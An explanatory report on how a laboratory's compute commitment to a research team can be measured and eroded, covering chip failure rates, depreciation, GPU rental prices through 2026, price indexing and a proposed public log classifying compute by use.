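Usable chips = installed chips × share in service × availability × share of running time that produces kept work

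A chip is in service if it is neither a spare nor waiting for a long repair. Availability is the share of hours in which the chips in service can run programs.

A training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a crash, it normally restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats everything since then, so the chips were busy during that time but their work was not kept. Engineers measure kept work with the effective training time ratio, which *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) defines as the fraction of elapsed time spent on productive training.

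For the research team, the calculation might be 20,000 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 16,416. Each factor comes from a different log.

| Factor | Value | Chips left | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 20,000 | 20,000 | Inventory of serial numbers, with installation and removal dates |
| Share in service | 96% | 19,200 | Maintenance tickets and the list of spares |
| Availability | 95% | 18,240 | System error logs and the scheduler's record of when each server could accept jobs |
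| Kept work | 90% | 16,416 | The training program's log of checkpoints and restarts |

The team therefore gets 82% of its nominal chips, or 143.8 million GPU-hours a year instead of 175.2 million.

Real logs are messier than the table suggests. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket records the GPU, the type of fault and when it occurred, but gives the closing time only "when available". Without a closing time, an auditor can't tell how long the GPU was out of service. Hardware faults made up 41% of the tickets, software faults 46%, and problems with the building or its environment 13%, so counting every ticket as a hardware fault would more than double the true number.

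The laboratory also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. It could count an outage of more than 24 hours against the share in service and a shorter one against availability. Crashes can also be counted twice when the laboratory converts chips into operations. The 40% utilisation in the example must cover only the time spent on work that was kept, because an average over the whole run would already include the time lost to crashes. On that basis, the team's 16,416 usable chips perform about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP a year, compared with 2.5 × 10^26 for the full 20,000.

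A chip that is slow but still running lowers utilisation without affecting any of the four factors. Meta found that one slow chip could hold back thousands of others in the same training run, which lowers their utilisation too.

### Evidence from large fleets

The best-known failure figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 were unexpected and occurred about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Effective training time was still above 90%, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

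Meta has since improved on the Llama run, which had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. Effective training time rose to between 95% and 97%. ByteDance achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

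Part of Meta's improvement came from "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", which helps the training run but takes the isolated chips out of service. A company could raise its effective training time by removing more chips, so a report giving only that figure would make the fleet look better than it is.

Effective training time also depends heavily on the size of the job. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips stop for the 10-minute recovery, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) are productive. Meta redesigned its software so that most of the cluster keeps training while the affected part restarts, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80% on the same hardware. Before blaming old chips for a fall in the research team's kept work from 90% to 80%, an auditor should check whether the team started running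 larger jobs.

For availability, the most detailed study is by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They analysed Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, using this formula:

Availability = average time to failure ÷ (average time to failure + average time to repair)

Availability was 99.4% for A100 servers and 99.3% for H100 servers. Repairs took an average of 0.88 hours for the A100 servers and 2.2 hours for the H100 servers. These rounded figures imply that an A100 server failed roughly every 6 days and an H100 server roughly every 13. Cui and colleagues assumed that every critical GPU error took the server down, which may overstate the downtime, but they left out failures with other causes, such as the network.

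Both results are far above the 95% minimum that the laboratory's provider guarantees in the example. Availability depends heavily on how long repairs take. If the A100 servers failed twice as often, their availability would drop only to 98.8%. But one repair of an H100 server took 19 hours, and if every repair took that long, the H100 servers' availability would be about 94%.

The data from Delta can't show whether chips get worse with age, because it covers 895 days for the A100s but only 146 for the H100s, and the two chips differ in design as well as age. The newer H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip, possibly because they have more memory.

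The share of hardware in service depends mainly on spares and long repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 servers and kept 4 more as spares, so 94% of the servers were in service when everything worked. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 of Delta's H100s and found that the job would need 31 spare GPUs, about 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. If recovery took 5 minutes instead of 2.2 hours, 2% would be enough.

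Long repairs may be a bigger problem for old chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM's AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to servers and a repair takes two weeks, between 1% and 2.5% of the servers are out of service at any time. If the vendor has stopped making the part and a repair takes two months, the range is 4% to 10%.

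### Why an interruption is not a lost chip

Many interruptions end with a restart on the same hardware. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which restarting solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but another, of 256 GPUs, in which it could solve 73%. One faulty machine can also cause many interruptions. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

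Old chips can still be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. Only eight of the 58 incidents required new hardware: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. However, the operators had stress-tested the chips beforehand, so the weakest ones probably never entered service.

GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama run, or about 246 in 54 days. At that rate, about 10% of the chips would cause an interruption each year. This doesn't imply that a chip lasts ten years, because most of the chips that caused interruptions may have gone back into service, and the 54-day run was too short to show what happens in a chip's fifth year.

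Failure rates don't even transfer reliably from one run to a larger one. Scaled up in proportion to 100,000 GPUs, the Llama rate gives a failure every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a field study of 504 newer Nvidia chips, cites the same figure for a cluster of that size. The rate from Meta's 32,000-GPU job, again with eight chips to a server, gives a failure every 50 minutes at that size, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes.

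A proper lifetime study follows individual chips for years, including those that don't fail. The best data comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses records of 19,319 of Titan's GPUs over nearly seven years. Counting only each GPU's first failure, 1,127 lost contact with their server and 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error. The other 78% had not failed when their records ended, so their lifetimes are unknown, but leaving them out would make the average lifetime far too short. GPUs at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom.

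*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, may have made this mistake. It draws on an earlier analysis of Titan, in which GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and assumes that 0.3 of the world's AI computing stock wears out each year. If Titan's chips had failed at that rate, 88% would have failed within seven years. Some were installed late, but even after two years of service 45% would have failed, twice the share in the data. The 2.8 years is therefore probably an average over only the chips that failed.

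### Depreciation and the dispute over useful lives

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. This is called depreciation, and the number of years is the chip's useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to the company's expenses over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Choosing the longer life raises profits in the early years without any change in the chip.

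The large cloud companies mostly depreciate servers and networking equipment over five or six years. Meta lengthened its estimates, which added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. In 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was making the technology change faster. Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* calculates that if Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends $108 billion on servers, its annual expenses rise by $18 billion with a six-year life and by $36 billion with a three-year life.

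In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that the useful lives companies assign to this hardware are too long. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" in a post quoted in CNBC's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, he expected this to inflate earnings by 20.8% at Meta and 26.9% at Oracle. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, his main reason is that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years.

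Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed. He said at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Burry is right that new chips can make old ones uneconomic. GB200s provide more capacity per megawatt than H100s, so a laboratory that is short of electricity might remove its H100s while they still work. But old chips can still earn money after new ones are released, especially during a shortage. Nadella's reply doesn't account for Rajgopal's point that an old chip can work and still be worth much less than its value in the accounts, because its owner could buy the same computing capacity for less today. Resale prices are some evidence of what old chips are worth, but few people trade the chips, and prices swing with shortages.

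The accounting life of the chips doesn't change how many GPU-hours the team gets from them, so the dispute matters less for a compute commitment than it seems. Suppose the laboratory bought the team's H100s for $26,000 each, or $520 million in total. After three years, the same chips would be worth $260 million in the accounts with a six-year life and nothing with a three-year life.

A six-year accounting life is management's forecast, usually for a whole class of equipment. The laboratory could remove the chips in year four to free up electricity, or keep running them in year eight, when their accounting value is zero. An auditor needs the removal dates in the inventory to find out how long chips stay in use. Published accounts are little help. In February 2026, none of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle listed depreciation separately on its income statement, and most companies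 won't have to break it out until 2028.

### Signs that a company is hiding ageing

The clearest warning sign is a report that counts only installed chips. Suppose the team starts with 20,000 chips, and each year 3% of those still working fail permanently and the laboratory doesn't replace them. After three years, about 18,250 still work. If the other factors haven't changed, the number of usable chips has fallen from 16,416 to about 14,980. The laboratory can still report 20,000 installed chips if it leaves the broken ones in their racks.

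A report should also raise suspicion if it gives no availability figure, or only an average for the whole laboratory. If the team's 20,000 chips were available 85% of the time and the laboratory's other 80,000 were available 98% of the time, the average would be 95.4%, which looks fine even though the team has much worse hardware than everyone else.

The last thing to look for is a replacement rule, which should specify when a chip counts as lost, how soon the laboratory must replace it, and with what. For example, the laboratory could promise to count any chip out of service for 30 days as lost, and to replace it with one of the same or a newer type within another 30 days. Without a deadline, a broken chip can stay "under repair" until the commitment ends. If the rule doesn't specify the type, the laboratory can replace the team's broken chips with older ones that other teams no longer want.

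A falling chip count isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the laboratory may have replaced broken H100s with a smaller number of faster chips.

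## Recalculating a commitment when prices and total capacity change

A laboratory can meet the terms of a compute commitment and still leave the team that relies on it with less compute or a smaller share of the total, even if no hardware fails. If the example laboratory promises its research team $350.4 million a year and rental prices rise, the team gets fewer GPU-hours for the same money. If it promises 20,000 H100s and then buys hundreds of thousands of other chips, the team keeps its H100s but has only a small share of the laboratory's compute.

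Whether the real commitment has fallen depends on which measure an auditor compares from year to year. It could be the team's usable compute, its share of the laboratory's total, or what it can accomplish with its compute. These measures can move in opposite directions. A team could have more chips than last year but a smaller share of the total, and still be unable to run its experiments on the laboratory's newest model.

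### One promise over three years

Suppose the laboratory's fleet triples each year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first year to 900,000 in the third. OpenAI grew at about that pace. According to the figures that Epoch AI uses, its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 a year after that. Suppose also that an H100-equivalent costs $2.00 an hour in the first year, $2.60 in the second and $1.50 in the third. The table shows how many H100-equivalents the team gets under four versions of the promise, with its share of the fleet in brackets.

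| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's fleet | 100,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Price per hour | $2.00 | $2.60 | $1.50 |
| Promise of 20,000 H100s | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (6.7%) | 20,000 (2.2%) |
| Promise of $350.4 million a year | 20,000 (20%) | 15,400 (5.1%) | 26,700 (3.0%) |
| Promise of 20% of the original fleet | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (6.7%) | 20,000 (2.2%) |
| Promise of 20% of the current fleet | 20,000 (20%) | 60,000 (20%) | 180,000 (20%) |

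Failures and downtime would lower the team's usable compute in every row, by about 18% at the rates in the previous section.

The fixed budget buys 175.2 million GPU-hours in the first year and 134.8 million in the second, 23% less. In the third year it buys 233.6 million, a third more than in the first year. The laboratory could then truthfully announce that the team's compute had grown by a third, although its share had fallen from 20% to 3%.

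A promise of 20,000 chips and a promise of 20% of the original fleet give the same numbers here, but they can differ if the laboratory retires old machines. OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" was of the second kind. If the example laboratory interpreted such a promise as a fifth of the original machines still running, retiring 50,000 of them would leave the team with only 10,000 H100s.

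Only a commitment to a share of the current fleet keeps the team at 20%, and it is by far the most expensive version. At the third year's price, 180,000 H100-equivalents cost $2.37 billion, compared with $263 million for 20,000.

### Rental prices since 2023

Real prices have changed more than the invented ones in the table. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and just over $2 through 2024, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis publishes a longer history, with contract prices from a survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and no region specified. The table gives the middle half of the range for customers who pay 25% in advance. SemiAnalysis's composite index combines the survey with prices collected from cloud companies and online marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds the most weight.

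| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Composite H100 index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | No figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
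| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | No figure |

Until late 2025, providers had plenty of spare chips and cut prices to keep them in use. Demand for running AI models then grew faster than supply, according to SemiAnalysis, first because more people used freely available models and then because of AI agents and video generators. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall further as Nvidia delivered its newer Blackwell chips. Memory prices also rose sharply in early 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI laboratories renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so few of those chips came back onto the market.

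Prices for the rest of 2026 come from several other indexes. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives the September figures from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives Ornn's B200 prices for the spring. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports prices from the data company Silicon Data. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) quotes the tracker Liquid Compute, and the index of completed rentals comes from EconoTimes.

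| Chip | Date in 2026 | Price per hour | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early August | Nearly $3 | Silicon Data |
| H100 | 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn |
| H100 | 16 October | $2.74 | Completed rentals from smaller cloud companies |
| H200 | 7 September | $4.56 | Ornn |
| B200 | Early March | $2.31 | Ornn |
| B200 | Late April | $4.95 | Ornn |
| B200 | Early August | $5.50–5.80 | Silicon Data |
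| B200 | 7 September | $6.75 | Ornn |
| B300 | October | $7.72 | Liquid Compute, United States |
| B300 | Late November | $7.19 | Liquid Compute, United States |

None of these is a one-year contract price, and joining them into one series would be misleading. Silicon Data priced the B200 at just under $5 in January, more than twice Ornn's price in March. The H100's apparent drop between September and October is also misleading, because the index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% over the previous 30 days.

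Between January and October, Ornn's prices rose 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, but only 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In November, Nvidia told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice their original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but the indexes also show prices rising.

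By late November, prices for newer chips had started to fall in the United States. The B300's price fell 7% in about a month, and SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%. SemiAnalysis reported SpaceX's cut in a note, which *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) treats as a sign that the whole boom is ending. One supplier's discount is too little evidence for that conclusion, and there may be a simpler cause. A US rule of 16 November stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and some of the operators who had served them put their chips up for sale.

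In China, the shortage got worse, and one reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents had risen nearly 10% since mid-November. But the H100 was fairly cheap to rent there in September. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives a top rate of 85,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta, or about $2 per GPU-hour. A commitment in dollars therefore needs to specify the region as well as the chip.

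### List, spot and contract prices

A list price is the hourly rate a provider advertises for on-demand chips. Providers seldom change it, so when demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price jumps later. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour from October 2025 to January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and had sold out by February. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 in one step on 1 October.

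Average list prices can also change because the set of chips on the list has changed. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows the median on-demand rate for the newest generation of chips rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase may come from expensive models like the B300 being added to the group. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

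A spot price is the current rate for spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. Spot prices can get very high in a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200 on Amazon's spot market. Spot capacity suits short experiments that can restart after an interruption.

Most of the market's rental volume is under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. Longer contracts usually cost less per hour. In August 2025, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour on a three-year contract and $1.50 to $2.00 on a one-year contract. A team that needs the same chips all year should use the contract price for the length of its commitment.

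A contract also delays the effect of a price change. If the laboratory rents the team's chips at $2 an hour for three years, the team's budget buys the same number of hours throughout, even if market prices change. The full change takes effect at renewal, when the same $350.4 million would rent only 10,000 H100s if the rate had doubled.

### The share of the total

A falling share matters most if the laboratory gives the additional chips to capability research. In Gan's model, nine times the compute makes capability research three times as fast. The research team would still have its 20,000 H100s but would have less time to finish its work before the models it studies go out of date.

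If the additional chips all serve customers, the fall in the share is much less worrying. Suppose the laboratory uses 50,000 H100-equivalents for capability research in all three years. The team's share of the total still falls to 2.2%, but the team has 40% as much compute as capability research throughout. For a safety team, this ratio is more informative than a share of the company's total compute, although an outsider needs more data to calculate it.

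The size of the fall also depends on how the laboratory measures its fleet. According to a November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. If the laboratory's fleet grew at those rates and the team's capacity stayed the same, the team's share would fall from 20% to 7.7% by peak speed, or to 4.3% by capacity to run agents.

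### What the compute can accomplish

The calculation so far treats an H100-hour as equally useful every year, which is too pessimistic because researchers find better methods that let the same chips do more. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that costs $1 million in the first year would cost $77,000 in the second and about $5,900 in the third.

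On this baseline, even the worst year in the table looks like a large improvement. The team has 23% fewer GPU-hours in the second year, but it could do about ten times as much work of a fixed standard with its budget.

The rate at which prices fall is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that they fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. The argument does not depend on the exact rate, because even the lowest of these estimates is large enough to support it.

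But a team with a fixed set of chips won't get the full benefit. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces. The team's H100s can run the better algorithms, but the hardware itself doesn't improve. Competition among sellers can lower the price of using a model without making the team's chips faster. The hardware part is probably much smaller than the rest. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or roughly 1.5-fold growth a year.

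The price of computing time and the price of model output can move in opposite directions. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. GPU rents rose over much of the same period. A team that mostly used finished models to write code or analyse data benefited from these changes, while one that rented chips to train its own models had to pay more for them.

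Cheaper performance doesn't restore the team's position if the team studies the newest and largest models, because those models keep taking more compute to train. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the largest training run takes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, which is all the compute the team's 20,000 H100s can supply that year. The next table compares later runs with what the team could do in the same year.

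| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Part of it the team could do with 20,000 H100s | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Part of it the team could do with 20% of the current fleet | 100% | 60% | 36% |

By the third year, the team could probably reproduce a first-year model very cheaply. That would be useful for some experiments, but the team couldn't learn from it whether the third-year model deceives its users, since a larger model may behave in ways the older one doesn't.

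Safety researchers rarely need to repeat a whole training run. Many of their experiments use or fine-tune a finished model, which costs far less. But these experiments tend to get more expensive as models get larger and write longer answers. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. The price of testing the best available model can therefore hold steady or rise while the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

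Better methods also help everyone else in the laboratory. If they make each chip-hour ten times as productive for both the team and capability research, the ratio between the two doesn't change. A fixed amount of compute is therefore a reasonable promise for work on small models or on a fixed set of questions, but a poor one for work that has to keep up with the frontier.

### Indexing a budget to prices

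A laboratory that promises dollars can adjust the amount to the rental price:

New budget = original budget × current price ÷ original price

At $2.60 an hour, the team's budget rises from $350.4 million to $455.5 million. At $1.50, it falls to $262.8 million. The team can pay for 20,000 H100s in both cases, and the laboratory carries the price risk. The laboratory pays most during a shortage, when the rest of its compute is expensive too. It could limit the budget increase to 20% a year, but at $2.60 the team would lose 8% of its hours.

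Linking a budget to an index that doesn't track the price of the chips being rented can undo the protection. Suppose a laboratory had set a budget in October 2025 to rent 20,000 H100s at the one-year price of $1.70 an hour, or $297.8 million a year. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, but the composite index in the same SemiAnalysis data had slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. A budget linked to that index would have shrunk slightly and paid for only about 14,300 chips. The shortfall can be even larger when the index tracks a different chip. If a team used H200s but linked its budget to Ornn's H100 price, the budget would have grown by 35% from January to October 2026 while the rent grew by 160%, and the team could have paid for only about half its original hours.

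In late 2026 S&P Global Energy launched daily US price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. These are easier to write into a commitment than a news report of an index, because they specify the chip, region and type of service, and S&P has no chips to rent. But they cover on-demand and interruptible capacity, so they may move differently from the contract price a large team pays.

The company also publishes its assessments per million tokens, but a drafter should avoid that version if the team needs chips. If token prices fell by 60%, a budget linked to them would drop from $350.4 million to $140.2 million, even if GPU rents were rising.

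The promise should use a quarterly average price, because prices can jump within weeks. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month to 7 September 2026. The promise should also name a replacement index in case the publisher discontinues the original or changes its method. An index preserves the team's ability to pay for chips, but only a reservation secures chips when there are none to rent, as in March 2026.

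If the laboratory owns its chips, it has to decide what to charge the team for them. A manager could then cut the team's hours by raising the internal price, even if market prices haven't changed. Stating the promise in GPU-hours instead of money avoids this.

### Combining a floor with a share

The laboratory could promise the team 20,000 H100-equivalents or 5% of its current fleet, whichever is greater. The team would have 20,000 in each of the first two years and 45,000, or 5% of the fleet, in the third. At the table's prices, this would cost $350.4 million, $455.5 million and $591.3 million in the three years. This promise would be much cheaper than a 20% share in the third year, but the team's share of the fleet would still fall from 20% to 5%.

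The higher the share, the more the laboratory gives up if it grows quickly. It may also have to supply chips faster than the team can use them. A team built around 20,000 chips would need more engineers and different experiments to make good use of 180,000. The laboratory could deliver increases six months late to give the team time to prepare, but if the fleet triples every year, this delay cuts a 20% share to about 12%.

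As with any share, an auditor can check this promise only by counting the laboratory's whole fleet.

### Requiring newer chips

A refresh clause requires the laboratory to replace the team's hardware at set times or after a specified event. The clause has to say whether the laboratory must replace the chips one for one or only match their total capacity. Replacing 20,000 H100s with the same number of GB200s gives the team 50,600 H100-equivalents. If the laboratory only has to match the old capacity, it can supply about 7,900 GB200s, which reduces its electricity use but gives the team no more computing capacity.

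Replacing H100s one-for-one with B200s would have roughly doubled the annual cost at Ornn's prices for 7 September 2026, from $575 million for 20,000 H100s to $1.18 billion for 20,000 B200s. The B200s had 2.27 times the peak speed, so they were only about 9% cheaper per unit of peak speed.

For some work, newer chips outperform older ones by much more than their peak speeds suggest. SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips did a year earlier. This may overstate the hardware's advantage, because the comparison leaves out any software improvements for Hopper during that year. The better reason for a refresh clause is that a team with old chips may be unable to run the newest model at a useful speed, or at all.

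The laboratory could replace the team's chips every two years, but a fixed date may fall just before a new generation arrives. It might instead promise to start replacing them once newer chips provide half of the laboratory's total capacity, and to finish within six months. The team will lose some time moving data and adapting programs, so the laboratory should keep the old chips running until the new cluster passes a test.

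### Restating past figures

The simplest remedy is to calculate every year on the same basis. Suppose the laboratory keeps the team at 20,000 H100s while the price rises from $2.00 to $2.60 per GPU-hour. Spending on the team rises by 30%, which the laboratory could announce as a larger commitment to research. At the first year's price, spending is $350.4 million in both years.

The laboratory should also restate the team's share, using the same definition of total capacity for every year. If it starts counting rented chips in the third year, it has to include them in the totals for the first two years, or part of the fall in the team's share will come from the new definition.

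Restating the commitment takes some staff time and may reveal to competitors how fast the fleet is growing or what the laboratory pays for chips. It does not give the team more compute, but it would show the fall in the team's share alongside any increase the laboratory announces.

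## Recording, classifying and publishing compute use

To restate a team's share for past years, a laboratory needs a record of what its chips were doing. Dean and Larsen propose a method that starts with such a record and ends with a public report. They want outsiders to see whether AI companies have moved compute out of capability research, and the same record would also show whether the example laboratory's research team got its 20%. Anthropic also considers compute a good thing to track, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

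### What goes into the log

A workload is any job that occupies chips, such as a training run, a test or a stream of customer requests. Under Dean and Larsen's method, the company records in a database how many GPU-hours each workload used, on what type of chip and when. The other details it records depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | User | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
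| External inference | Customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, text of the exchange, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, number of tokens, text, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, number of tokens, text, and the workloads being monitored |

One entry in the example log records a training program that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. The entry lists the employee, the program and the dataset, so anyone with access who doubts how the company classified the run can check what the chips were training.

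Jobs are linked because AI agents can start work themselves. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent might use only a few GPU-hours to write an experiment, then launch it on thousands of chips. Without a link between the two jobs, the agent's own compute use would look trivial, and nobody could trace the experiment back to the request behind it.

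The log leaves out the text if a customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which the company does not keep it. The company then has to classify the workload from the account, the model and the number of tokens. A company could exploit this by running its own experiments through such an account and logging them as customer service.

### From hours to percentages

The company next converts all the hours into H100-equivalent hours. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per GB200, the 96,000 hours of training become about 243,000. AI systems and employees then sort the workloads into capability and non-capability work.

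Idle chips need a separate estimate because they have no workload to log. The example laboratory's 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log adds up to 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million should be idle time. But a training run missing from the log would produce the same gap, so the laboratory should also check the idle hours against its maintenance records.

The next table gives Dean and Larsen's illustrative result. They invented the percentages, and the last column applies them to the example laboratory.

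| Use | Share (invented) | GPU-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 million |
| Serving customers, with the text later used for training | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Capability research | 64% | 21.5 million |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

Customer conversations that the company trains on help make its models more capable, so Dean and Larsen add that 2% to the 64%, which gives the 66% in their scenario without a slowdown. In the slowdown scenario, customers get 51% of the compute. Internal inference has no row of its own because they divide it by purpose. A coding agent's compute counts as capability research if the agent is helping train a better model, and as non-capability research if it is helping with work that doesn't make models more capable.

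### What the company publishes

The report would include the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies an auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with a project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

A sample of that size would catch large errors much more reliably than small ones. If 10% of the compute in the non-capability category belonged to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the misclassification from the company's own description of the project.

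Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements carry a penalty. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying.

Dean and Larsen don't think the penalty would be enough by itself. Executives might lie anyway, or employees might deceive them. The figures could also mislead without anyone lying, because once a company has a target for its capability share, its staff have a reason to resolve every doubtful case in the same direction. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified research and work the company moves to computers outside its own fleet, and they recommend that the report state explicitly that the company does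 neither. Even so, they consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, and propose further audits for that purpose.

### Where safety research ends

The hardest part of the method is deciding which research counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Typical examples are running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference to support any of these.

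The rule classifies some actual research awkwardly. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, but it also makes the model more useful, so all of the compute counts as capability research. Removing instructions for making weapons from the training data is a form of data filtering, which is on the list, but it does not make the model more capable and so should not count.

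Tests are also hard to classify, because a company can use the same reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, to test a model or to train it. One entry in Dean and Larsen's example log appears to be an evaluation program that uses a set of these environments. Whoever classifies the job can't tell from the program's name which use it was, and has to check whether the results changed the model's parameters or guided later training.

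The right category for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, may change after a company publishes its report. A study intended to detect deception could lead, a year later, to a faster way to train models. The company would then have to decide whether to correct its old reports. If it did not, it could keep classifying similar studies as non-capability research long after learning that such work can advance capabilities.

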